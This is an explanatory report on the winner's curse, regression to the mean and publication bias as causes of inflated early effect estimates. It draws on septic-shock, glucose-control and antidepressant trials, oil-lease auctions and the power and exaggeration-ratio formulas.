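# Winner's Curse and Decline Effects in Early Evidence for Interventions

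## Why the first result is often too good

The winner's curse is the tendency of an estimate to be too high because someone selected it for being high. The name comes from auctions, but the same thing happens in research on medical treatments, teaching methods and social programmes, where the first studies of an intervention tend to report larger benefits than later ones. Researchers call this decline in reported benefits the decline effect, whatever its cause. The winner's curse is one of several causes, and probably the least intuitive, because it operates even when everyone involved has worked carefully and honestly.

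A treatment for septic shock, in which an infection makes blood pressure collapse, did much better in an early trial than in three larger ones that followed. *Early goal-directed therapy in the treatment of severe sepsis and septic shock* (Rivers et al., 2001) tested six hours of fluids, drugs and other support, which emergency doctors adjusted to reach fixed targets for blood pressure and oxygen. Among its 263 patients, 30.5% of those given the new treatment died in hospital, compared with 46.5% of those given standard care. American and European intensive-care societies recommended the approach in 2004, 2008 and 2012, primarily because of that one trial, according to the commentary *Management of septic shock*. *Early, Goal-Directed Therapy for Septic Shock* (Rowan, Angus et al., 2017) pooled the three larger trials, which included 3,723 patients at 138 hospitals. Within 90 days, 24.9%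 of patients given the treatment had died, compared with 25.4% of those not given it.

### A small trial in numbers

An effect size is the measured difference an intervention makes, on a stated scale. In the 2001 trial, it was 16 fewer deaths per hundred patients. An effect size is less reliable the more it would vary if the same doctors repeated the trial.

Suppose a drug truly lowers the death rate from 30% to 25%, and a hospital tests it on 200 patients, split at random into two groups of 100. The true effect is 5 percentage points, but the hospital will seldom observe exactly 5, because chance can put more of the patients who would have died anyway in one group than in the other. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true effect that chance alone produces, is about 6.3 points here, larger than the effect itself.

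The P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment were useless. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its P-value is below 5%. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (Peto, Pike and colleagues, 1976) explains to doctors without statistical training that the P-value is not the probability that the treatment is useless. It adds that events with a probability below 5% are still quite plausible, such as rolling a double six with two dice.

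In the example, the observed difference has to be at least roughly 12 points to be significant. The probability that a trial reaches significance given the true effect is called its power, and here it is about one in eight. The hospital would need about 2,500 patients to raise the power to 80%.

Now consider only the lucky trials, the one in eight. A hospital might record 18 deaths with the drug and 32 without it, a difference of 14 points with a P-value of about 0.02. Its doctors would be right that the drug works and wrong about the size of the benefit by a factor of almost three. They could hardly have done better, because in a trial this small no significant benefit can be anywhere near the true 5 points. (Statisticians call the average factor of overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio.)

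A replication is a new study of the same question in new participants. Peto and colleagues advised anyone checking other people's work to repeat the protocol exactly, so that nobody could blame a disappointing result on a minor difference in procedure. Even an exact replication cannot copy the luck that contributed to the original result.

### The oil-lease auctions

Three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, worked out the logic in 1971. AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved* traces the phrase "winner's curse" to their article. Oil companies had been submitting sealed bids for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. The area had plenty of oil and gas, but the engineers calculated that since 1950 the investment had paid less than "the local credit union".

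Thaler (1988) sets out their explanation in *The Winner's Curse*. If an oil tract is worth the same to every company, and each company's experts estimate its value without bias, the average of all the estimates is correct. Individual estimates still vary a great deal because nobody can see the oil. Companies whose experts guessed high tend to bid high, so the winner is usually a company whose experts guessed too high. *On Competitive Bidding* turned the argument into a formal model, confirmed it, and showed that it holds well beyond the original case.

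The error grows with the number of bidders. If the tract is worth $10 million and the estimates follow a bell curve around that value with a standard deviation of $3 million, the highest of three estimates averages about $12.5 million. With ten companies it averages $14.6 million, and with fifty $16.7 million. More bidders means more chances for one estimate to be far too high, even though each expert is as accurate as before. The engineers remarked that a bidder may feel fine after beating two or three others but should feel "ill" after beating fifty.

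A company that bids its own estimate will therefore overpay on average. One that understands the problem bids less, because it asks what the tract is likely to be worth given that every other bidder valued it lower. This is why Thaler distinguishes losing money from disappointment, since a cautious winner can still make a profit, but a smaller one than its experts forecast. Disappointment is the version that applies to research, where an intervention turns out to have a smaller benefit than expected.

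The effect is easy to produce in a classroom. In experiments that Thaler describes, Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01, so winners overpaid on average even though the students as a group underestimated the value.

Whether the oil companies lost money is less clear. One group of economists examined 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and calculated an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Another group, using a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, concluded that the firms had made money, though 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have made more by bidding lower. The reasoning of Capen, Clapp and Campbell is better supported than the claim that the industry lost money by ignoring it.

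### From auctions to trials

Simpson (2022), in *A Recipe for Disappointment*, applies the same logic to randomized trials in education. Each trial's estimate is the true effect plus an error from the random allocation of pupils, and a policy maker who looks for large estimates will tend to pick trials in which the error raised the estimate. Simpson simulated many studies whose true effects, on a standardized scale, were spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and gave every study a standard error of 0.25. Studies with a true effect of 0.6 had an average estimate of 0.6, but studies with an estimate of 0.6 had an average true effect of only 0.48, and in about 1.5% of them the intervention did harm.

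Both statements are correct, and much of the confusion about early results comes from mixing them up. "This method is unbiased" means that, for a given true effect, the estimates from many studies average out to that effect, whereas a reader of the literature has to infer the true effect from a published number. Nobody in Simpson's simulation hid a study or manipulated the data.

In real literatures, some results also stay hidden, and Peto and colleagues had described the consequences in medicine decades earlier. They imagined 1,200 small trials in progress around the world, each large enough for about 25 deaths. In 1,000 of them, the treatments being compared are equally good. In the other 200, the new treatment prevents a third of the deaths, which would be a major advance. At the usual threshold, about 50 of the 1,000 trials of equal treatments will show a significant difference by luck.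 A small trial has only a 25% chance of detecting the real advance, so about 50 of the other 200 will also reach significance. Half of the significant results are then false alarms. Large trials, with about 250 deaths each, are much more reliable. Out of 100 comparisons of equal treatments and 20 real advances, they yield about 5 false alarms and 19 true discoveries.

These counts were educated guesses, and the group thought that perhaps a tenth or more of all studies produce false positives, where the theory allows a twentieth. They also argued that trials in which the new treatment does significantly better get published and talked about, while trials that find no difference, especially small ones, rarely attract much attention. They concluded that even when a new treatment does work, the first few published studies will "almost always" overestimate how much. They reached this conclusion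 by deduction, without surveying early and late trials. They advised concentrating on trials so large that they would have been published whatever the result.

### Regression to the mean

When a second study finds a smaller effect than the first, the winner's curse appears as regression to the mean. A case selected for an extreme measurement tends to be less extreme when someone measures it again. Francis Galton noticed this pattern in the nineteenth century, when he found that very tall parents tend to have children who are tall but shorter than they are. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives a numerical version of Galton's example. If the correlation between the heights of parents and children is 0.5, the best prediction for the child of a parent one standard deviation above average is a height half a standard deviation above average.

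Leroy and Frongillo (2026), in *Time to Stop Focusing on Catch-Up Growth*, give an example of regression to the mean that doesn't involve heredity. Two people measure the same 200 children within minutes of each other. The 20 children who were shortest in the first set of measurements have a higher average height in the second. Some of them were in the bottom 20 partly because the first measurer recorded them as slightly too short, and the second measurer didn't repeat the error. The 20 shortest children in the second set likewise have a higher average height in the first, so the difference isn't due to growth or the passage of time.

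If a nutrition programme follows only the shortest children and has no comparison group, the children will seem to improve even if the programme had no effect. Leroy and Frongillo worry that researchers mistake this apparent improvement for success.

When people choose a trial to replicate because its result was striking, the replication can find a smaller effect even if the treatment has not changed. If they had chosen the trial without regard to its result, the replication would be as likely to find a larger effect as a smaller one.

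### Chance, bias, selection and real change

Four things can make an early result larger than a later one, and the septic-shock trials are useful for distinguishing them.

Random error is the part of a study's result that is due to chance, and it shrinks as the number of patients grows. The 2001 estimate of 16 fewer deaths per hundred came from 263 patients and had a standard error of about 6 points, so its 95% confidence interval included true benefits from 4 to 28 fewer deaths per hundred.

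Enrolling more patients does not reduce bias, a flaw in a study that pushes its estimate in one direction. If the doctor who judges whether patients have recovered knows which of them received the new drug and hopes it works, the doctor's judgments will favor the drug just as much in a trial ten times as large.

Each study may be sound by itself, but selection happens when people decide which results to publish, cite or act on. Guideline writers noticed the septic-shock trial among the single-hospital trials of its day because it reported saving 16 patients in every hundred. When a small trial reports an effect that large, chance has probably inflated the estimate.

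The true effect may also have changed. The commentary *Management of septic shock* puts short-term deaths from sepsis at around 30% in the early 2000s and just over 18% some twelve years later. In the trial by Rivers and colleagues, 46.5% of the comparison patients died in hospital. In the later trials, 25.4% died, even though those investigators counted deaths over 90 days. If ordinary care had by then absorbed the useful parts of the protocol, the gap between the groups would close even though the protocol worked as well as before. Defenders of the treatment objected in *Early goal-directed therapy* that the later trials differed in how ill the patients were and in how much fluid they had received before randomization. A later review, *Fluids or vasopressors for the initial resuscitation of septic shock*, notes that blood-oxygen readings at the start were also better in the later trials,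 but cautions that the investigators took them at a different point in treatment.

Rowan and colleagues tested part of this by looking separately at patients in worse shock and at hospitals whose usual care involved less fluid or fewer blood-pressure drugs. They saw no benefit in either. That counts against the idea that better ordinary care explains everything, but doesn't rule it out, since even those hospitals were treating patients long after guidelines had adopted the 2001 result. Luck, selection and improving care may all have contributed to the missing 16 points, and these trials can't show how much each one did.

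### Smaller, null or reversed

"It failed to replicate" can describe three different outcomes. In the mildest, the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated* (Ioannidis, 2008) gives the example of a 70-gene test that predicts how breast cancer will progress. The test separated patients with good and bad prospects almost perfectly in the first study and again in a check on 19 more patients. In a later group of 307 women, it identified 90% of those who went on to do badly but correctly cleared only 40% of the rest. The test has some predictive value, but far less than doctors had first hoped.

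How much a null result (no statistically significant difference) tells us depends on the size of the study. Peto and colleagues calculated that when two groups fare about equally in a small trial, one treatment could still easily have double the death rate of the other. Even with about 250 deaths, a difference of 20% in either direction remains possible. The pooled septic-shock result is a strong null by this standard, because the data are compatible with perhaps four fewer deaths per hundred patients or three more, but not with anything close to 16 fewer.

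A reversal, in which a later, better study finds an effect in the opposite direction, is stronger still. Tight control of blood sugar in intensive care is an example. In 2001 Van den Berghe and colleagues reported that among 1,548 patients in a single surgical unit, using insulin to keep blood sugar in the normal range cut hospital deaths from 10.9% to 7.2% (reviewed in *International recommendations for glucose control in adult non diabetic critically ill patients*). In the same group's second trial, of 1,200 medical patients, the treatment did not reduce deaths, yet many professional organizations recommended it and hospitals adopted it quickly, as *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* recounts. *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (2009) then randomized 6,104 patients in several countries. Under tight control 27.5% died, compared with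 24.9% under the looser target, a statistically significant difference.

But a reversal is also an estimate with its own standard error. *A Patient-Level Meta-Analysis of Intensive Glucose Control in Critically Ill Adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled individual records from 20 trials and more than 14,000 patients. In hospital, 27.3% of patients died with tight control and 26.8% without it, a null result. The pooled data showed neither the early benefit nor most of the later harm, although episodes of dangerously low blood sugar were more than three times as common under tight control.

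## Small studies and the significance threshold

The drug in the earlier hospital example truly prevented 5 deaths per hundred patients, but a trial of 200 patients could not produce a significant result close to 5. How much such results overestimate the true effect depends on one number, the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the true effect divided by the standard error of the study's estimate. In that trial, the ratio was 5 divided by 6.3, or about 0.8. With the same drug and ten times as many patients, it would have been about 2.5.

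### Cutting out the middle

If a trial has no bias, its estimate follows a bell curve centred on the true effect. In units of standard errors, the curve has a standard deviation of 1 and its centre is the signal-to-noise ratio. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. We can see what this threshold does by discarding every estimate between −1.96 and 1.96 and averaging the sizes of the rest.

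If 10,000 trials each estimate a true effect of exactly one standard error, their estimates average 1, measured in standard errors. About 1,685 of them lie above 1.96, and about 15 lie below −1.96, where the treatment seems to do harm. The power is therefore about 17%. The 1,700 significant estimates have an average size of about 2.5, so the exaggeration ratio is 2.5. The 15 that point the wrong way are sign errors, and they make up about 1% of the significant results. The 8,300 nonsignificant estimates average only 0.7, and discarding them removes the low values that would bring the overall average back to 1.

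For the general case, write δ for the signal-to-noise ratio, Φ(x) for the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and φ(x) for the height of the curve at x. Then:

power = Φ(δ − 1.96) + Φ(−δ − 1.96)

The first term counts the estimates above the upper cut-off and the second counts those below the lower one, so the second term divided by the power is the rate of sign errors. The exaggeration ratio is:

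[φ(1.96 − δ) + φ(1.96 + δ) + δ × (Φ(δ − 1.96) − Φ(−δ − 1.96))] ÷ (δ × power)

The expression in square brackets adds up the sizes of the significant estimates. Dividing by the power turns that total into an average, and dividing by δ gives the ratio of that average to the true value. Statisticians had known from simulations that this ratio rises as power falls. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) gave the first formal proof in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*.

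| True effect (standard errors) | Power | Average size of significant estimates (standard errors) | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 2.4 | 4.8 | 9% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 2 | 52% | 2.8 | 1.4 | under 0.01% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 3.1 | 1.1 | about one in a million |

The third column barely changes in the upper rows. Even for a treatment with no effect, significant estimates have an average size of 2.3 standard errors. So in a weak study, the size of a significant estimate depends mostly on the standard error and hardly on the treatment.

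Simulations by Ioannidis show how little a reader can learn from such an estimate. He used odds ratios, where 1 means no association. With 250 people in each of two groups, the median odds ratio among significant results was 1.51 when the true value was 1.10, and 1.60 when the true value was 1.25. The second association is more than twice as strong as the first, but the published numbers would look much the same. For the true value of 1.25, the median was 2.73 with 50 people per group and 1.29, close to the true value, with 1,000.

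Van Zwet and Cator proved that when power is below 50%, the 95% confidence interval around a significant estimate contains the true effect less than 95% of the time. In the worked example, it does so 84% of the time. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but doesn't help with this problem. It lowers the power and lets through only the more extreme estimates, so true effects are exaggerated even more. If the 10,000 trials had to reach a P-value of 0.005, fewer than 4% of them would succeed, and those would overstate the effect 3.2-fold.

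Published effects can seem inflated even if journals reject nothing, because a reader who looks only at significant results applies the same filter. Journals that reject nonsignificant results make the problem worse. In 1926, the statistician Ronald Fisher recommended filtering results this way, writing that he preferred to "ignore entirely all results which fail to reach this level".

### When the direction is wrong as well

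When a study has very low power, a significant result doesn't reliably show even whether an intervention helps or harms. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, illustrated this with a survey about the 2012 US presidential election that found a 17-percentage-point difference in women's voting preferences between parts of the menstrual cycle. The P-value was 0.035, which implies a standard error of about 8.1 points. Polls had shown Barack Obama's support varying by only 7 points over the whole campaign, so Gelman and Carlin took 2 points as the largest plausible difference.

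With a true effect of 2 points, the survey had a power of 6%. Significant results from surveys like it would overstate the effect about 9.7-fold on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign. (The 9.7 comes from simulation, and the exact formula gives 9.5.)

A sample can be too small in this sense even if it contains thousands of people. Another study, of 2,972 Americans, reported that 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. Most known influences on the sex ratio at birth shift it by 2 points or less, and Gelman and Carlin expected any effect of attractiveness to be well under 1 point. With a standard error of 3.3 points, a difference had to exceed 6.5 points to be significant. If the true difference was 0.3 points, a significant result would overstate it about 25-fold and have the wrong sign roughly 40% of the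 time.

The usual check, calculating the study's power from the observed difference of 8 points, would not have caught this. It would have given about 68%, which looks respectable. A study with low power can reach significance only if its estimate is large, and calculating power from that large estimate makes the study look well powered. Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, points out that power calculated this way only restates the P-value. A result exactly at the 5% threshold yields 50% power, whatever the sample size.

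Gelman and Carlin therefore insist that the assumed effect come from outside the study, but critics can attack the method by disputing that assumption. Someone who believes that hormones can move votes by 15 points will calculate a power of 46% for the election survey and see little reason to worry. Gelman and Carlin accept that the effect size is an assumption and recommend trying a range of values. They argue that having to state a number makes researchers look at the existing literature.

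*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* is more skeptical of Gelman and Carlin's errors of sign (Type S) and magnitude (Type M). It argues that these quantities are useful for teaching but do little to help anyone design or interpret a study. One alternative it prefers is the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would be statistically significant in a given study. In the election survey this is about 16 points, and calculating it doesn't require a guess about the true effect. An implausibly large critical effect size is a good warning sign, because any significant estimate from that study would be implausible whatever the true effect is. But it doesn't tell a reader how much to discount the 17-point estimate, which seems to require some view of the likely true effect.

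### What the Cochrane trials show

For medical trials, that view can come from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, which collects the results of tens of thousands of randomized trials. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) extracted the main result of 23,747 of these trials and estimated how large the true effects were compared with the standard errors.

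Researchers cannot observe the true effect in any one trial, but they can recover the distribution of true effects across many trials. A trial's z-value is its estimate divided by its standard error. If the trial is unbiased, the z-value equals the signal-to-noise ratio (the true effect divided by the standard error) plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Because this error is independent of the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the z-values across trials is 1 larger than the variance of the signal-to-noise ratios.

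Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn found that a mixture of four bell curves, all centred on zero, fitted the z-values well. They then subtracted the variance of the noise, which is 1, from the variance of each curve. For example, one curve accounted for 30% of the trials and had a standard deviation of 2.40, or a variance of 5.76. Subtracting 1 leaves a variance of 4.76, or a standard deviation of 2.18. The four narrower curves together describe the true signal-to-noise ratios.

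The median ratio was 0.84, which corresponds to a power of 13%. About 88% of the trials had less than the 80% power that researchers conventionally aim for. If a trial with the median power reaches significance, its exaggeration ratio is 2.9. In the weakest quarter of trials, power was 7% or less and the exaggeration ratio was at least 6.3.

Van Zwet and colleagues also report that a result just at the significance threshold overstates the true effect by a median factor of about 1.7. This is consistent with the 2.9 because the two factors describe different sets of results. The 2.9 is the average overstatement among significant results when a trial with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.84 is repeated many times. The 1.7 is the median overstatement across all trials with a z-value of 1.96, whatever their true effects. Trials of better treatments reach 1.96 more often, so the typical signal-to-noise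 ratio among these trials is about 1.15.

Someone planning a trial of a treatment with a known, modest effect should worry about the 2.9. A doctor reading a published result doesn't know the true effect and needs the 1.7. Simpson's simulated education trials involved the same distinction. (The 1.7 is also the kind of number that a shrinkage estimator needs, and the same paper proposes one.)

A follow-up paper, *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023), sorted 23,551 of the trials by P-value. It estimated that among results with a P-value between 0.01 and 0.05, 95% have the right direction, but half overstate the effect by at least 56% and a quarter overstate it almost threefold or more. Below 0.001, the direction is almost always right and the median overstatement is 16%. A significant medical trial is therefore usually a fair guide to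 whether a treatment helps, but it is much less reliable about the size of the effect.

In the same analysis, results that narrowly miss significance, with P-values between 0.05 and 0.1, overstate the effect by a median of 74%, more than significant results do. Van Zwet and colleagues conclude that "winner's curse" is something of a misnomer. Ioannidis, however, holds that inflation requires both a threshold and low power.

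The two views differ mainly in whether they hold the true effect or the estimate fixed. A given estimate is likely to overstate the true effect if it is large compared with the effects treatments usually have, whether or not it is statistically significant. The threshold matters in practice because it determines which large estimates people hear about.

These figures depend on the database being reasonably complete, since missing disappointing trials would make the typical true effect look larger than it is. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) reanalysed the 23,551 z-values with a method that allows for selective reporting, and its results are consistent with a limited amount of publication bias. The figures are also averages over all of medicine. *A New Look at P-values for RCTs*, a 2024 lecture by van Zwet, Schwab and colleagues, lists as a "thorny"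 issue whether any particular trial belongs with all the others.

### Why low power need not mean bad planning

A well-designed trial can still have low power to detect the true effect if the treatment turns out to be much less useful than people had hoped. Investigators usually choose a sample size that gives 80% or 90% power to detect a benefit large enough to matter to patients. For 90% power, that benefit has to be about 3.2 standard errors. The median true effect in the Cochrane trials was 0.84 standard errors, roughly a quarter of that. As van Zwet and colleagues put it, "Finding good treatments is not easy!" Slow recruitment and unexpected variation among patients also reduce power.

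This defence works only if investigators chose the target effect honestly. Gelman and Carlin note that when a funder demands a power calculation, researchers have a strong motive to assume a large effect, because this makes a small study look adequate. The Cochrane data can't distinguish trials with sensible targets and disappointing treatments from trials whose investigators adjusted the target to fit the budget, though the exaggeration is the same in both cases.

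### Stopping a trial early for benefit

In many large trials, a committee reviews the results while the trial is running and can end it if the new treatment seems clearly better. This applies a threshold while the standard error is still large.

In a trial with 80% power to detect the true effect, that effect equals 2.8 standard errors in the full sample. After a quarter of the patients, the standard error is twice as large, so the true effect equals only 1.4 standard errors. If the stopping rule requires an estimate of at least 3 standard errors, the trial can stop at this point only if its estimate is more than double the true effect. A strict rule protects well against adopting a useless treatment, but it guarantees that trials that stop very early overestimate the effect.

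*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions and had not stopped early. Reviewers who could not see the results decided which trials matched. The comparison used the relative risk, the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it.

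On average, the relative risk in truncated trials was 0.71 times that in the matching trials. If the matching trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the truncated ones would typically show a 43% reduction. For 39 of the 63 questions, the matching trials together showed no significant benefit.

The gap depended heavily on how many deaths or other outcome events had occurred before the trial stopped. The ratio was 0.37 with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 with 200 to 500, and 0.88 with more than 500. Once Bassler and colleagues adjusted for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference to the gap.

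Several statisticians objected strongly. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, compared the analysis to a clinical trial in which someone waits to see which patients do well and then assigns those patients to the treatment group. Trials stop early because their results are good, so their results are better than those of the trials that continued. In the same exchange of letters, Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that bias is a property of a procedure, and that it is negligible across all the trials run under a stopping rule. They held that leaving truncated trials out of a pooled analysis would itself create a serious bias. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that trials stopped for benefit tend to overestimate that benefit, but called the bias modest and noted that methods for correcting it already existed.

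The critics are right that 0.71 doesn't measure a defect in stopping rules. But a doctor who changes practice because of one trial that stopped early is relying on a result selected for being large, and the critics' objection confirms that such results tend to overstate the benefit. The size of the overstatement is less clear. In their reply, Bassler's group pointed to a second comparison, which used all the trials on each question, including the truncated ones, and gave a ratio of 0.85. By that measure, a true 20% reduction would appear as 32%. They suspected that 0.85 still understated the exaggeration, because an apparent success can discourage further trials that would correct it.

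Ending a trial early may still be the right decision, since continuing would mean withholding a treatment that probably works. But it gives a worse estimate of how well the treatment works, which matters most when the treatment is expensive, has serious side effects or competes with another one.

### Planning the next trial

An inflated estimate also makes the confirmatory trial too small when researchers use it to choose the sample size. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it has to detect. If the first estimate is twice the true effect, the next trial will have a quarter of the patients it needs.

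If the true effect is one standard error, as in the earlier example, significant estimates will be 2.5 standard errors on average. A team that takes the 2.5 at face value and wants 80% power will plan a trial only about a quarter larger than the first. Its real power will be 20%. To reach 80%, the team would need almost eight times as many patients as the first trial had. Four times out of five, the second trial's result will not be significant, and people will say that the first result failed to replicate, even though the treatment works as well as before. The other one time in five, the second trial will overstate the effect about 2.2-fold on average and will seem to confirm the original estimate.

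Tanboga describes the same sequence with hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which patients in two groups die or have some other event. A small trial reports a hazard ratio of 0.65, a 35% reduction, and the investigators calculate that 500 patients will be enough to confirm it. But the true ratio is 0.92, the second trial finds no significant effect, and everyone blames the drug. A trial designed to have 80% power to detect a ratio of 0.65 has only about 8% power to detect 0.92, and would need about 27 times as many events to reach 80% power.

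Van Zwet and Cator warn that small pilot studies are an especially poor basis for these calculations, because their power is often extremely low and a significant pilot result is probably a gross overestimate of the effect. For Cochrane trials with P-values between 0.01 and 0.05, van Zwet and colleagues estimate that the original result has the correct direction 95% of the time, but that an exact repetition would be significant in the same direction only 37% of the time. A single non-significant replication of the same size is therefore weak evidence that the first finding was a fluke.

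### Is significance in a small sample more impressive?

Many researchers mistakenly believe that a significant effect found in a small study must be a strong one, because significance is hard to achieve with few participants. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2019) discusses this belief, which Loken and Gelman named the fallacy of "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger".

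One example is a psychology experiment with 33 people in each group and a small but realistic true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which gives it 13% power. No estimate between −0.49 and 0.49 can be significant, so the researcher can report either a non-significant result or an effect at least about two and a half times the true size. Significant estimates are large because smaller ones can't reach significance with this design, and they would have to be just as large if the true difference were 0.1.

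A related mistake is to treat a small P-value as proof that the study had high power. Van Zwet and colleagues calculate that if trials typically had 80% power, about a quarter of P-values would be below 0.0005. In their data, an exact repetition of a trial with a P-value between 0.001 and 0.005 has only a 58% chance of success. False positives also make up a larger share of the significant results from small trials than from large ones, as in the counts by Peto and colleagues.

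There are exceptions, because whether a study is too small depends on the size of the true effect. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney, who also wrote to defend early stopping, cite a trial that added radiotherapy to chemotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus and stopped randomizing after 90 evaluable patients. After three years, 30% of those who received radiotherapy were alive, compared with none of the others. Ninety patients were enough because the effect was so large, and the matching trials that had not stopped early found a benefit of similar size.

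## Unpublished studies and flexible analysis

So far, this report has mostly covered how readers and guideline writers notice large, significant results and overlook the rest. Selection also happens before publication. Researchers, companies and editors decide which studies appear, and researchers decide which analysis of a study to present. Publication bias arises when favourable results are more likely to be published, so that published results differ systematically from all results. Flexible analysis is the freedom to choose outcomes, exclusions and models within a single study, which lets researchers find or prefer a favourable result. A complete list of trials would expose the unpublished ones, but it would not show whether researchers had changed the main outcome of a published trial.

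### The file drawer

In 1959 the statistician Theodore Sterling pointed out that when journals print only significant results, researchers don't learn that others have already tested an idea and found nothing. They keep testing it independently until someone gets a significant result by chance, and that result is published. If 20 groups each test a useless treatment, the probability that at least one finds a significant difference is 64%.

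The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the file drawer problem in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes the worst case he imagined, in which the journals contain only the 5% of studies that are false positives, while the other 95% sit in researchers' drawers.

The file drawer also inflates the apparent benefits of treatments that work, even when some nonsignificant results are published. Take again 10,000 trials of a treatment whose true effect is one standard error. If journals publish every trial with a significant benefit and one in five of the others, the published estimates average 1.6 standard errors. Averaging all the published trials therefore overstates the benefit by 60%, and adding more trials published the same way makes the estimate more precise without reducing this bias.

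### Antidepressant trials at the regulator and in the journals

Identifying unpublished studies requires a list of the studies that researchers started. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one for new drugs. A company must register every trial it intends to use to support an application, state in advance how it will analyse the data, and later submit the results, including raw data that the agency's statisticians reanalyse. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with publications in medical journals. The files covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients.

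| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Most "questionable" trials missed their main outcome but succeeded on several secondary ones. The FDA considered 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of those published in journals (48 of 51) appeared to be positive.

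Eleven of those 48 were trials that the FDA had not judged positive. In each, the drug had no significant effect on the outcome the company had specified in advance, and the article presented some other, positive result as the main one. Nine of the 11 articles left out the original outcome.

Both filters therefore contributed, and comparing effect sizes gives a rough estimate of each one's share. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 0.31 standard deviations of the depression scores in the FDA's data for all the trials, 0.37 in the FDA's data for the published trials alone, and 0.41 in the journal articles about those trials. The missing trials account for about 0.06 of the 0.10 difference, and the way researchers analysed and reported the published ones accounts for about 0.04. The journals overstated the benefit by 32% overall and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

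All 12 antidepressants worked, in the sense that each beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled its trials. The typical trial had about 150 patients. If the true effect is 0.31 and a trial splits 150 patients evenly between drug and placebo, its power is a little under 50%, so about half the trials of a working drug should miss significance. That is close to what the FDA saw. Many of the nonsignificant results that companies or journals hid were probably due to chance in small trials, and hiding them made a modest benefit look dependable.

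Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or editors had rejected them. They also counted a trial as unpublished if it appeared only in an article that covered several trials, so their count of 23 unpublished trials is probably somewhat too high.

Reporting later improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, covering 30 trials and 13,747 patients. The FDA judged 15 of these trials positive, and all 15 appeared in journals. Of the other 15, companies published seven accurately and left six unpublished. The last two appeared only in a pooled article, which handled dropouts differently and presented a positive result first. For the older drugs, companies had accurately reported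 only about one in ten unsuccessful trials. The inflation in effect size was 0.05 for the newer drugs, half that for the older ones.

All of the remaining inflation came from two drugs. For one of them, vilazodone, journals had published two successful trials, and the FDA had data from five more that were unsuccessful. The effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's data. However, the five unsuccessful trials mostly tested doses other than the 40 milligrams that had succeeded. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the average effect size for the four drugs was 0.33 in both sources. But the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials, so this narrower comparison leaves out many of the failures and doesn't show that the journals were accurate.

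Between the two groups of drugs, leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part in the improvement, though they acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough on their own. With only four drugs, the habits of one or two companies could also explain much of the change.

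### When a refutation is easy to publish

Once a claim is well known, editors may also favour studies that flatly contradict it. An early literature can swing from one extreme to the other because striking claims and striking refutations are both easier to publish than middling results. John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos called this pattern the Proteus phenomenon, after the Greek god who could rapidly change his shape.

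*Early extreme contradictory estimates may appear in published research* (2005) tracked when the most and least favourable results appeared in 44 collections of studies on whether a gene variant is linked to a disease and 37 collections of randomized trials, adding the studies in each collection year by year. In genetics, the most favourable result appeared at the first comparison in 22 collections, and the least favourable in 10. At the second comparison, the least favourable result appeared in 15 collections and the most favourable in 5. If the timing were random, neither extreme would tend to come first.

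The randomized trials showed no such sequence. *Early extreme contradictory estimates in published research*, a conference summary of the work by Ioannidis and Trikalinos, suggests that opposite extremes follow each other quickly when researchers can produce data quickly or when the effect truly varies widely between studies. A geneticist with stored blood samples can check a rival's claim within months, but a large trial takes years, and doctors may act on the first extreme result in the meantime, as they did with septic shock.

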